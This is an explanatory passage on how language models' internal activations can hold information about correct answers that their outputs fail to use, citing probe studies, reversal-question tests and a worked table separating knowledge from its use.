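A model's activations sometimes contain information about the right answer that its output does not reflect. Orgad's team trained probes on the activations at the words of an answer to predict whether the answer was right. They then used the probe to choose among 30 answers the model had given to the same question. For questions that Mistral usually got wrong, or got right about as often as wrong, the probe's choices were in some cases 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's normal answers.

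The researchers propose this as a way to diagnose errors, not to prevent them. They trained the probe on answers labelled right or wrong, and it worked poorly on a different kind of task. Much of its remaining success there could be matched using the probabilities of the output tokens. The activations therefore do not seem to contain a single signal for truth that every task shares.

*Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which researchers sampled 1,000 answers to a question from a model and none was right. When they added the right answer to the list, a probe ranked it above every wrong one. The model had enough information for the probe to recognise the answer, but did not produce it in any of the 1,000 samples.

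Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap in newer models without reading their activations. Most of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but none did worse on reversed questions when the right answer was among the choices. Larger versions of Google's Gemma 3 stored far more facts than smaller ones, but a larger share of their errors involved facts they had stored and could not recall.

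For 10–20% of the facts, the leading models had consistent recall only with reasoning. Results from Laubrock and from Ravulapalli and Chadha show a comparable gap for the truth of negated statements and for information in the prompt.

Having a map and using it are therefore separate causes of right answers. For example, if a model's activations contain the right information for 70% of questions, and the model uses it in 60% of those cases, it gets 42% right (0.7 × 0.6), ignoring lucky guesses.

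| Change | Information available | Information used | Right | Wrong, if it always answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% | 42% | 58% |
| Better map | 90% | 60% | 54% | 46% |
| Better use | 70% | 90% | 63% | 37% |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 81% | 19% |

The better map alone removes 12 points of error, but it removes 18 when the model also uses the map's information more reliably. A developer could therefore make an existing map more useful by improving post-training, without changing the map itself. A test that records only the answers would not show whether the map or the model's use of it had improved.
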